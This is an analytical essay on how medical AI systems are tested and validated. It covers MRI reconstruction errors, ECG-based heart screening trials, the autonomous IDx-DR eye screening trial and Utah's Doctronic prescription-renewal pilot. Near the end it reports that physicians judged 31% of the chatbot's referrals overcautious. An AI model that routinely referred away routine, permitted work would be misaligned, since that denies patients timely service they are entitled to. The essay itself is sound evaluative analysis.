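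Current products also use learned assumptions to fill in or clean up data, which is what causes these errors, but it is much less clear how often they make them. The 2020 challenge is poor evidence about SwiftMR. Its maker, AIRS Medical, won all three categories, but the winning network worked from k-space, while SwiftMR works on finished images. Clinical comparisons have mostly found small differences. *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* covers 25 patients who had scans of the eye socket. The network's images had sharper edges, and two radiologists were about equally confident of finding lesions with either method. The more experienced radiologist preferred the conventional images for showing tissue inside the structures.

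### Tests with known contents

Since radiologists cannot tell what is missing from a patient's scan, manufacturers also use phantoms, which are physical or digital test objects with known contents, such as grids and discs. The FDA offers software with digital phantoms for measuring properties such as geometric accuracy, sharpness and the visibility of faint objects. Because engineers know every object in a phantom, they can see what the network has lost. But Kc and colleagues warn that simple shapes on a uniform background cannot show what false features a network will add to a patient's image.

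Some tumours are barely brighter or darker than the tissue around them, so faint objects need a separate test. In a low-contrast detectability test, a program called a model observer examines images with and without a faint object in a known place. Testers can express how well the program distinguishes the two kinds of image as an AUC, the measure the Michigan researchers used for the sepsis score.

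Even the standard tools for this are in dispute. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes a detectability test for CT. PEER, a group representing public employees, filed an *Information Quality Act Demand for Correction* (2025), partly on behalf of an FDA scientist, that calls the test's core method "unfalsifiable and unreliable". It followed with an *Information Quality Act Request for Reconsideration* (2026). Kc and colleagues, who also work at FDA, make the narrower criticism that such tests cover only the objects chosen for them, while hallucinations are variable and often unpredictable.

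### What one product had to show

FDA (2025) cleared a new version of Sonic DL, GE HealthCare's network for accelerated MRI, in June. The company had to show that it was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, in this case an earlier version for heart scans. The new version also handles 3D scans of any part of the body. GE reported these results for it:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
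| Similarity to complete data | SSIM of at least 0.8 at every acceleration up to twelvefold |
| Low-contrast detectability | Fell as acceleration rose; at eightfold, comparable to a conventional method at fourfold |
| Brain volumes in 15 complete scans | Relative error below 5% for most regions |
| Unfamiliar objects inserted into patients' scans | Preserved in all cases, with a "low risk of hallucination" |
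| Three radiologists' review of 120 image series from 54 people | Diagnostic quality, and pathology in agreement with conventional images |

An SSIM of 0.8 looks undemanding, since the fastMRI finalists all averaged above 0.9 and some of their images still contained false anatomy, though scores from different data are not strictly comparable. The test with inserted objects is the most relevant to the main concern, because it tests the network on things it has never seen. But GE's summary does not give the number of objects or any figure for the risk. For AIR Recon DL, another GE network, which FDA (2025) cleared in December, the company inserted faint objects into the raw data of only four brain scans, and a single radiologist assessed 34 sets of images.

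GE used its results to recommend a default acceleration of fourfold to sixfold for brain scans on a 1.5-tesla scanner and sixfold to eightfold on a 3-tesla one. These factors are not directly comparable with those in the fastMRI challenge, because a 3D scan can skip lines in two directions. Hospitals may exceed the recommended ranges. At twelvefold, measurements of cortical grey matter differed from those in the complete scan by 9 millilitres on average, compared with 3 millilitres for the conventional method. GE acknowledges that small, faint lesions may be harder to detect at very high acceleration and leaves the trade-off to clinicians' judgment. But clinicians looking at an accelerated image cannot see which lesions are missing from it, so a firm limit in the software would protect patients better.

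SwiftMR's main acceptance criteria are less informative. At its lowest setting, the program had to raise the signal-to-noise ratio by at least 40% in at least 90% of the test data, and also make edges slightly sharper. A program that erased a faint lesion along with the noise could pass both tests. AIRS Medical also says it verified that using SwiftMR after another network does not harm anatomical fidelity, but its summary gives no figures.

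### Comparing diagnoses

A more direct approach is to test whether the faster scan changes the diagnosis. Radiologists disagree with each other even about conventional scans, so an interchangeability study asks whether replacing one conventional scan with a fast one makes them disagree more:

extra disagreement = disagreement (one fast, one conventional) − disagreement (both conventional)

Suppose two radiologists disagree about whether the cartilage is torn in 10 of 100 knees when both use conventional scans, and in 11 when one of them uses a fast scan. Disagreement has risen by one percentage point. The two types of scan count as interchangeable if this increase is reliably below a margin fixed in advance.

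Keen's *Facebook AI accelerates MRI exams* reports that the first clinical study of this kind, by Recht and colleagues, found AI-accelerated knee scans interchangeable with conventional ones and rated their image quality higher. *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* (2023) tested 170 patients who were scanned both ways, whereas the fastMRI challenge had only simulated fast scans by deleting data. Six radiologists read every examination. The fast scans took little more than half as long as conventional ones and were diagnostically equivalent.

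Such studies come close to operational testing because they use real patients and radiologists' judgment. But each result holds only for the network and acceleration tested. *Diagnostic interchangeability of deep convolutional neural networks reconstructed knee MR images* (2020) compared two networks at sixfold acceleration. The deeper one produced images of acceptable or better quality in 95% of cases, and the shallower one in 60%. In *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols*, a study of 88 patients, radiologists detected 98% to 100% of rotator cuff tears at twofold acceleration and 95% to 98% at fourfold.

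In many other studies, radiologists only rate the images. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* used this method on 113 pairs of scans from 26 patients. Ratings can reveal blur and noise, but radiologists may rate an image higher because the network has replaced a lesion with smooth, healthy-looking tissue.

### Rare lesions

Even a good interchangeability study will miss rare problems. If a lesion occurs in 1 in 1,000 patients, the probability that none of 170 patients has it is

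(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁷⁰ ≈ 0.84

A study would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including even one case. The network in the 2023 knee study was trained on 298 examinations, so its training data probably didn't include such a lesion either.

A network can preserve features that were absent from its training data, as the heart-scan network did with the card symbols. The risk of error is greatest where the scanner has measured little and the network has to rely on its training. Kc and colleagues found such errors, including lost folds and thickened grey matter, in images of children's brains produced by a network trained on adults.

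Testers could collect scans of rare diseases and delete lines of the raw measurements to simulate a faster scan. This is hard to do realistically because hospitals usually discard the raw measurements and keep only the finished images. Inserting artificial lesions is easier, but it tests the AI only on shapes that someone thought to include.

Post-deployment monitoring is also weak here. If a later scan shows a tumour that the first one missed, doctors will naturally assume it has grown since then, and nobody will report the software. A hospital could provide system-level oversight by giving a random sample of patients both an AI-reconstructed scan and a conventional one and comparing the results, which would add some minutes per patient. It would need to repeat the comparison after a software update or a change in the sampling pattern, because Antun and colleagues found that a network can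 behave quite differently with a different amount of data.

### Whether conventional images are any better

Defenders of learned reconstruction can reply that conventional methods distort images too. Kc and colleagues provide some support for this. They took four scans of children's brains, simulated faster scanning, and applied their error-finding program to 196 windows:

| Method | Share of data used | Windows flagged |
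|---|---|---|
| Simple conversion of k-space | Almost all | 2 (1%) |
| Simple conversion of k-space | Half | 22 (11%) |
| Simple conversion of k-space | One third | 60 (31%) |
| Conventional method that favours smooth areas | One third | 42 (21%) |
| Neural network trained on adults | One third | 43 (22%) |

On this evidence, the missing data causes most of the harm, and the network repairs about as much of that harm as the conventional method does. But the sample is very small, and the count gives a slightly blurred edge the same weight as an invented structure. The conventional method was also tested in a slightly stricter setting.

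Conventional methods often come with mathematical guarantees of stability, which make their errors easier to predict, though not always easier to see. But the slow, complete scan is often unavailable in practice, and conventional scans are usually accelerated already. An AI-built image should therefore be compared with the scan the patient would otherwise have had. For someone in pain who cannot lie still, that may be a long scan blurred by movement, though the radiologist can see the blur and order another scan.

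## Heart disease read from an electrocardiogram that looks normal

A radiologist reading an AI-built scan may lack evidence that the network has removed, but a doctor reading an electrocardiogram (ECG) has the complete tracing. A neural network can still find signs of heart disease in it that the doctor cannot see, so showing the doctor more of the data, as the Allegheny tool might have done for its users, would not help.

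### What the tracing contains

Each heartbeat begins with an electrical wave that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. Electrodes on the chest and limbs pick up the small voltages that reach the skin. A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) lasts ten seconds and produces 12 curves, each following the wave from a different angle. Doctors use it mainly to find abnormal rhythms, blocked arteries and past heart attacks. They order an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the beating heart, to see the heart's walls and valves or measure how much blood it pumps.

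The usual measure of pumping is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after the beat) / volume when full

A ventricle that holds 120 millilitres of blood when full and 50 after the beat has an ejection fraction of 58%, which is normal. At 35% the ventricle is seriously weak, although the patient may feel well. Early drug treatment can delay heart failure, so these patients are worth finding.

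Mechanical faults in the heart can show up on an electrocardiogram. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* explains that a narrowed valve raises the pressure in the heart, and a leaking valve increases the volume of blood the heart must handle. Both change the size of the chambers and the way the electrical signal travels. Cardiologists know some of the resulting signs, such as delayed conduction, but other patterns are too subtle or complex for people to perceive.

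Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram*, trained a network at the Mayo Clinic to find such patterns. They paired each patient's ECG with an ultrasound measurement. Let *y* be 1 if the ejection fraction was 35% or less and 0 otherwise, and let *p* be the probability of a weak pump that the network computes from the tracing. The standard penalty for training a network of this kind is

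−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For a patient whose heart pumps weakly, the penalty is 0.11 if *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 if *p* is 0.1. A training program repeatedly adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. Because the right answers came from ultrasound, not from cardiologists reading the same tracings, the network could learn signs that no cardiologist had described.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Expanding Universe of Cardio-Oncology* reports that the team trained the network on 44,959 patients and tested it on 52,870 others. The network flagged 86.3% of patients whose hearts pumped weakly (its sensitivity) and correctly left 85.7% of the other patients unflagged (its specificity). Attia and colleagues also found that flagged patients with a normal ultrasound were about four times as likely as unflagged ones to develop a weakly pumping heart later. Some apparent false alarms may therefore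 have been early warnings, though a shared cause such as an old heart attack could also explain the link, by altering the tracing and later weakening the heart.

### Cardiologists and EchoNext

EchoNext, a network from Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian hospital, looks for a wider range of structural heart disease, including faulty valves, severely thickened muscle and high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Its developers trained it on more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds from 230,000 patients, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

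They also gave 3,200 ECGs to 13 cardiologists. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* reports that EchoNext was right 77% of the time and the cardiologists 64%. When the cardiologists could see EchoNext's risk score, their accuracy rose to 69%, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*. They would have done better by accepting every answer from EchoNext, so they must have rejected its correct answers more often than they corrected its mistakes. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because cardiologists do not normally diagnose structural disease from an ECG alone.

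The developers then ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had a heart ultrasound, without telling their doctors. It marked 9% as high-risk. Over the following year, 55% of the high-risk patients had an ultrasound for other reasons, and nearly three-quarters of those scans found structural disease, about twice the usual rate for a first ultrasound. Columbia DBMI estimates that scanning the remaining high-risk patients might have uncovered about 2,000 more cases. This assumes that they were as likely to be ill as the patients doctors chose to scan, which probably overstates their risk.

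### Trials in ordinary care

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports on EAGLE, a trial of the Mayo Clinic's network in 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG during routine care. Researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to receive the network's results or to work as usual. Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients whose teams received the results and 1.6% of patients whose teams did not, a difference of about five diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

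The network flagged 6% of patients. Their clinicians received an email suggesting an ultrasound, and further emails if they neither ordered one nor explained why not, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. Only 49.6% of the flagged patients had an ultrasound. In the other group, where nobody saw the flags, 38.1% of patients with a positive result had one. The flag therefore led to an additional scan for only about one flagged patient in nine.

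*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial of 13,631 patients treated by non-cardiologists in a Taiwanese hospital. Alerts raised the rate of new diagnoses from 1.1% to 1.5%, but in a different way. With alerts, doctors scanned 231 of 629 flagged patients and found a low ejection fraction in 34%. Without them, they scanned 248 of 583 such patients and found one in 20%. The alerts seem to have helped doctors choose whom to scan, perhaps because doctors who received them consulted cardiologists more often. Deaths within 30 days did not differ, but a month is a short time for heart failure drugs to show a benefit.

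Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined these trials with one of pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Screening produced 36% more diagnoses, or one extra for every 204 people screened. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty as high in their text but low in their table. The low rating is easier to defend, because clinicians knew which group each person was in and the Nigerian trial used a digital stethoscope as well as the ECG.

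More diagnoses do not necessarily mean healthier patients. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither the American nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show a benefit to patients. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that screening costs $27,858 per extra year of healthy life, but it projects the health gains from earlier studies of treatment.

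### Why a second look at the tracing does not help

EchoNext gives clinicians a yes or no for structural heart disease and, if yes, may name the kind, but it gives no reasons. A clinician who rechecks the tracing after a yes will often see nothing unusual whether or not the answer is correct, so rechecking provides almost no evidence about whether to trust it. This may be why the cardiologists remained less accurate than EchoNext even when they had its score.

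*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because a user lacks the skill or time to examine them, from systems that nobody could understand even in principle. Training can help only with the first kind. In one example, security software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard who reviews the video sees that there is no weapon. A clinician can't see the heart itself in an ECG, so they have to order a different test.

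Ultrasound is a good way to test the network's conclusion independently. It shows the heart's walls and valves directly and uses sound instead of electrical signals, so it is unlikely to repeat the network's errors. A patient without symptoms can also usually wait for the appointment. Doctors at NewYork-Presbyterian used ultrasound this way for a 45-year-old whose disease a standard evaluation had missed. The hospital's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* reports that EchoNext's flag led to further tests and eventually a heart transplant.

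Clinicians still have to decide whom to scan, and they can draw on what they know about the patient, such as symptoms, other illnesses and whether treatment would be worthwhile. The Taiwanese trial suggests they can do this usefully. But flagged patients they don't scan remain unchecked. Thao and colleagues report that 349 of the 692 flagged patients in EAGLE had no ultrasound. Among the 343 who did, 78, or 23%, had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. If the rate was the same among the others, clinicians left about 79 such patients undiagnosed, though the true number is probably lower if they scanned the patients who worried them most.

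### What regulators require

When the FDA authorised Viz HCM, which looks for an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, it set rules for all ECG software of this type. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* requires test data from at least three sites in different places, none of which the developer used for training. Makers must report results for relevant groups of patients and types of ECG machine, and warn users not to skip follow-up just because the software raised no flag.

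Several products have followed. RegDataLab's *QYE — Reduced Ejection Fraction Machine Learning-Based Notification Software Class II* lists 2025 clearances for low-ejection-fraction software from Anumana and Bunkerhill Health. Anumana's software for high pressure in the lung arteries was cleared in March 2026, as Debbarma (2026) reports in *FDA approves Anumana's pulmonary hypertension algorithm*. EchoNext was cleared in June, and Tempus's competing product for the same lung condition in August. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*, notes that the Tempus product is only for patients aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness and no known history of the condition. Restrictions like these raise the share of flags that are correct, because more of the people tested are ill.

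Pathwai, the company that sells EchoNext, tested it on 102,219 patients from four health systems in the United States and Canada. Cardiologists who had not seen the ECG findings read the ultrasounds. The FDA reports a sensitivity of 73.7% and a specificity of 75.2%. It also reports that the software met every acceptance criterion set before the test, but the public summary does not give those criteria, so an outsider cannot tell how demanding they were. EchoNext found fewer than half of the cases of severe thickening of the heart muscle.

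Clearance also rarely depends on evidence that patients do better. epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) summarises a journal article's finding that makers had validated almost all authorised AI devices only on accuracy or other indirect measures.

### How many flagged patients are healthy

Every patient in Pathwai's test had an ultrasound within 30 days of the ECG, usually because a doctor already suspected something, and 34.8% had structural heart disease. In a general clinic the share would be much lower. That changes the positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged patient has the disease:

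positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the prevalence is 5%, a figure chosen here for illustration, and that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 patients the results would be:

| | Prevalence 34.8%, as in the test | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 256 | 37 |
| Ill and missed | 92 | 13 |
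| Healthy and flagged | 162 | 236 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 490 | 714 |
| Share of flagged patients who are healthy | 39% | 86% |

At a prevalence of 5%, the clinic would have to scan 273 people to find 37 with the disease. Thao and colleagues use a price of $1,801 per ultrasound, so each case found would cost about $13,000. A clinician who saw six healthy patients for every ill one might conclude that the software was faulty, even though it was performing as it had in the test.

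Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the setting. A specificity of 75.2% would mean flagging about a quarter of healthy people, but in the silent run EchoNext marked only 9% of patients as high-risk. Either the developers used a stricter threshold there, or there were fewer false alarms among patients whom no doctor had chosen to scan. A clinic therefore has to measure the predictive value among its own patients, which it can do by tracking the share of follow-up ultrasounds that show disease.

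### Missed cases

The 13 missed patients in this example are a harder problem than the false alarms. An ultrasound corrects a false alarm, but the absence of a flag doesn't prompt anyone to order one. If these patients are diagnosed later, their disease may look new, as with a tumour missing from an AI-built scan.

In EAGLE, the estimate of the network's sensitivity depends heavily on patients who had no ultrasound. In the group whose clinicians saw the results, the network did not flag 10,881 patients. According to Thao and colleagues, only 1,879 of them had an ultrasound, which found 24 with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Among all scanned patients, the network caught 78 of 102 cases, or 76%. But 9,002 unflagged patients had no scan. If disease was as common among them as among the unflagged patients who were scanned, the network missed about 115 more cases. Including these and the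 estimated 79 cases among flagged patients without a scan lowers its sensitivity to 53%. The true figure is probably between the two, because doctors tend to scan the patients they are worried about, but it cannot be determined from the trial.

The FDA called missed disease the primary risk of Viz HCM, then reasoned that "the specificity is sufficiently high to address the risk of false negatives". This is wrong because specificity measures how often the software correctly rules out the disease in people who don't have it. The relevant figure is its sensitivity of 68.4%, which means it missed 92 of 291 patients with the disease.

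A missed case does more harm if the absence of a flag reassures the doctor. EAGLE found no sign of such reassurance. Its published rates imply that about 17% of unflagged patients in each group had an ultrasound, so clinicians who saw the results scanned these patients about as often as clinicians who did not. Clinicians might still become less careful after several years with a tool they trust, as people do with other reliable machines.

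A health system could estimate the number of missed cases by scanning a random sample of unflagged patients. If 1% of them had the disease, 1,000 scans would find about ten cases, enough to show that the true rate was probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. At the same price, the scans would cost $1.8 million. Several hospitals could share the expense if they used the same version of the software on similar patients.

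### Signals that no reviewer would notice

A network that can detect a weak heart from signs doctors cannot see may detect other things too. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. On X-rays the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. Body-mass index alone gave only 0.55, so the networks were not simply relying on body size. They still worked on images filtered so heavily that experts could no longer recognise them as X-rays. The researchers could not establish which features the networks used.

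This ability makes biased diagnoses possible, though it does not by itself cause them. If a developer trains a network on diagnoses from doctors who often overlooked a lung disease in Black patients, the network can learn to give Black patients lower scores for the same disease. Deleting race from the records would not prevent this, because the network can still infer race from the X-ray. A radiologist reviewing one patient at a time would see a low score and an X-ray, with nothing to suggest that race had affected the score.

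Noseworthy and colleagues (2020) found that a network could also partly infer patients' race from ECGs, but that the Mayo Clinic's detector of weak heart pumping was about equally accurate across racial groups. Training on ultrasound measurements probably helps, because they do not depend on whether a doctor suspected the disease. But they exist only for patients who had a scan, so a group with poor access to ultrasound will be underrepresented in both training and testing.

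Comparing error rates between groups can reveal such a bias if each group includes enough cases. According to FDA's decision on Viz HCM, the software found 75% of cases in men but 61% in women. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Among Black patients it found 20 of 31 cases, so its true sensitivity for them could be anywhere from about 47% to 79%, a range too wide to show whether it works less well for them than for others. It also found 74% of cases at one hospital and 58% at another, so each buyer has good reason to run its own test. Pathwai states that EchoNext's performance was acceptable in every group it examined, including by race, but its public summary gives no figures by group.

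Researchers can sometimes correct a model for a new hospital. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* describes testing a smaller version of EchoNext on an outside set of patients, then recalibrating it, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match how often disease occurs among them. But recalibrating for a whole hospital may not correct an error that affects only one group of patients.

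### Whether testing can replace explanation

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that well-tested accuracy can justify using a system nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still do not fully understand lithium. They have also adopted harmful treatments because the theory behind them sounded convincing. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain will miss disease it could have found.

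Rudin (2019) takes the opposite position in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Rudin argues that such models are often as accurate as opaque ones, especially when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure. She also objects to adding an explanation to an opaque model afterwards. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong without the user being able to tell when.

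A pneumonia model gives the best evidence for Rudin's side. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model trained on hospital records, which learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, but it arose because doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that was keeping them alive. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would only have confirmed the pattern, and the researchers recognised the danger because they could read the model's rule.

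London's best answer is that a system must be tested in the way it will be used. A trial such as EAGLE can show what happens when doctors act on a score, which accuracy on old records does not. This answer is convincing in principle, but few makers run such trials, and even EAGLE was too small to detect a fault that affects one patient in 10,000.

Rudin's proposal is hard to apply to ECGs because a readable model needs features that people can name, such as heart rate or the width of a wave, while the networks seem to owe part of their accuracy to patterns nobody has named. Developers could instead display a heat map of the parts of the tracing that most affected the result. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) warn in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* that such maps can mislead, and they recommend thorough validation instead. A map may highlight one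 wave without showing whether its height, width or timing mattered, and the clinician then supplies a plausible reason. Highlighting parts of the X-rays did little to help the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial of a biased model.

Explanations may be more useful to developers than to clinicians, because developers can spend weeks investigating whether a network relies on race or on the make of the ECG machine. A clinician with a flagged patient learns more from an ultrasound. Lenders have no equivalent test for refused applicants, so the case for a model that people can understand is much stronger in lending.

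## Eye screening and prescription renewal without a doctor in each case

Programs such as EchoNext leave the next decision to a clinician. Regulators in the United States have allowed two other medical programs to work without a clinician checking each result. IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, checks people with diabetes for eye disease, and no clinician interprets the images. In Utah, a chatbot from Doctronic is due to renew prescriptions by itself once physicians have reviewed enough of its decisions. Both programs rely on evidence gathered beforehand instead of a check on each result, but only the eye program had to meet published numerical thresholds.

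### The eye program and its trial

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This disease, diabetic retinopathy, causes more than 24,000 Americans a year to lose some or all of their vision, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Early treatment works well, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. For many patients, the realistic alternative to the AI system is therefore no examination.

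A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks within seconds whether they are clear enough and, if not, prompts the staff member to retake them. After three failures, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries again. A second algorithm then checks for signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. If so, the patient should see an eye specialist.

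Specialists have used these signs for more than a century and could look for them in the same photographs. The clinic leaves the specialist out because few are available. A specialist could still check the result, which is often impossible with an electrocardiogram. An auditor could therefore check a sample of results without ordering another test.

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites in 2017. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. IDx, the software's maker, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and withheld the results from IDx until the end.

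The study compared the program's results with diagnoses based on better evidence than the program had. Certified photographers took three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina as the program's did. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the three-dimensional pictures without seeing the program's results. A separate scan measured swelling at the centre of the retina.

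An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in an earlier laboratory study, but the system detected only about 87% in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the more demanding reference pictures, the less experienced photographers and a less selective choice of patients. A buyer who relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3 cases in 100, but it missed about 13.

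### What the thresholds proved

Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the program detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, partly because the trial had deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes, the results were:

| | Rate the trial had to rule out | Design goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
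|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of ill patients detected) | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of other patients cleared) | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The program passed the statistical test because the lower end of both intervals was above the corresponding figure in the first column.

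But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial gives strong evidence that the true figure is above 75% but does not prove that it is above 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the program exceeded the 85% goal, which is true only of their best estimate. Statistically, they used the goal to set the size of the trial, so that with 149 ill participants, a program that truly detected 85% of cases would have at least an 85% chance of passing.

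By a simple calculation, detecting 161 of the 198 cases, or 81%, would have been enough to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. If the true sensitivity was 87.2%, a trial that had to prove a sensitivity above 85% would have needed roughly 900 to 1,000 participants with the disease for even a 50% chance of success. Regulators can reasonably accept the smaller trial, but they should then describe 75% as the standard the program was shown to meet.

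Forty participants had no complete grading from the reading centre, which could have changed the result. When the researchers assumed that the program was wrong about all 40, its sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, just above the threshold.

The program could not read the photographs of another 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. If a clinic refers such patients to a specialist, the main drawback is an extra appointment. If it sends them home, the program in effect detects only 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. The clinic's procedure for unreadable images therefore affects safety as much as a few percentage points of accuracy would.

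The 25 missed cases were mostly less urgent. The program detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed that their sight was in danger. When the researchers also counted patients whose swelling was visible only on the separate scan, it detected 47 of 51. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly detected between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a specialist's examination would also have missed some cases.

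A specialist might, however, notice other diseases. The program was not built to look for an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, so it cleared 6 of the 11 people who had one. A clinic that treats a clear result as a full eye examination would falsely reassure these patients.

### Conditions, liability and experience since 2018

The FDA authorised the program in 2018 for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial used one model of camera and excluded people with blurred vision or other persistent symptoms. These are the program's operating conditions, so a patient who reports floating spots should see a specialist whatever result the program would give.

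The maker also accepts contractual liability for the program's results, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an innovative but exceptional arrangement. This is sensible because the company can test and correct the program, while a family doctor who has not interpreted the photographs has no basis for overruling it. But a patient may find it hard to prove that the program missed something, since disease found a year later may be new.

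According to the same review, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous program raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. This is good evidence that removing the specialist improves access. ACCESS does not show how accurate the program is in children, since the 2017 trial included nobody under 22, and it does not measure how much sight was saved.

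The same paper points out that removing clinicians also ends the continual feedback their corrections provided. As with the heart programs, follow-up examinations still reveal false alarms but few missed cases. Of the 581 people the program cleared in the trial, 25 were ill, or about 1 in 23. To find out whether this rate had risen, a clinic would have to send a random sample of cleared photographs to a specialist.

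### Utah's rules for renewing prescriptions

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules so that a company can test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms, which were signed in October 2025. Doctronic's service opened in January 2026.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The program checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a drug or change a dose. If the answers conflict or suggest a complication, it must pass the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

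The agreement removes the physician from individual cases in three phases:

| Phase | Renewals covered | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

The state later tightened the first step. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals, and the office must approve the move to phase 2. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of blood-pressure pills and 10 of blood thinners would have been enough to release both.

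The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the program, but sets no figure that it must reach, so these measures are not acceptance criteria. The office has been stricter with newer pilots in which AI starts treatment. Two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the company can apply for lighter review only after at least 95% agreement and no failure of the rules that force the program to stop. A similar condition would make Doctronic's agreement much stronger.

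### The first months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months, the program had recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

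If physicians would have renewed all the overcautious referrals and none of the other referrals, the program's decisions matched theirs on about 85% of all requests. On the same assumption, a program that renewed everything would have matched them on about 74%. High agreement is therefore easier to achieve than it sounds, because most requests are unproblematic.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure, with at least one of two physicians approving the renewal in 97% of cases. But the second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the other 91% of cases and objected as often as the first physicians did, they would have questioned about eight more cases in every 100.

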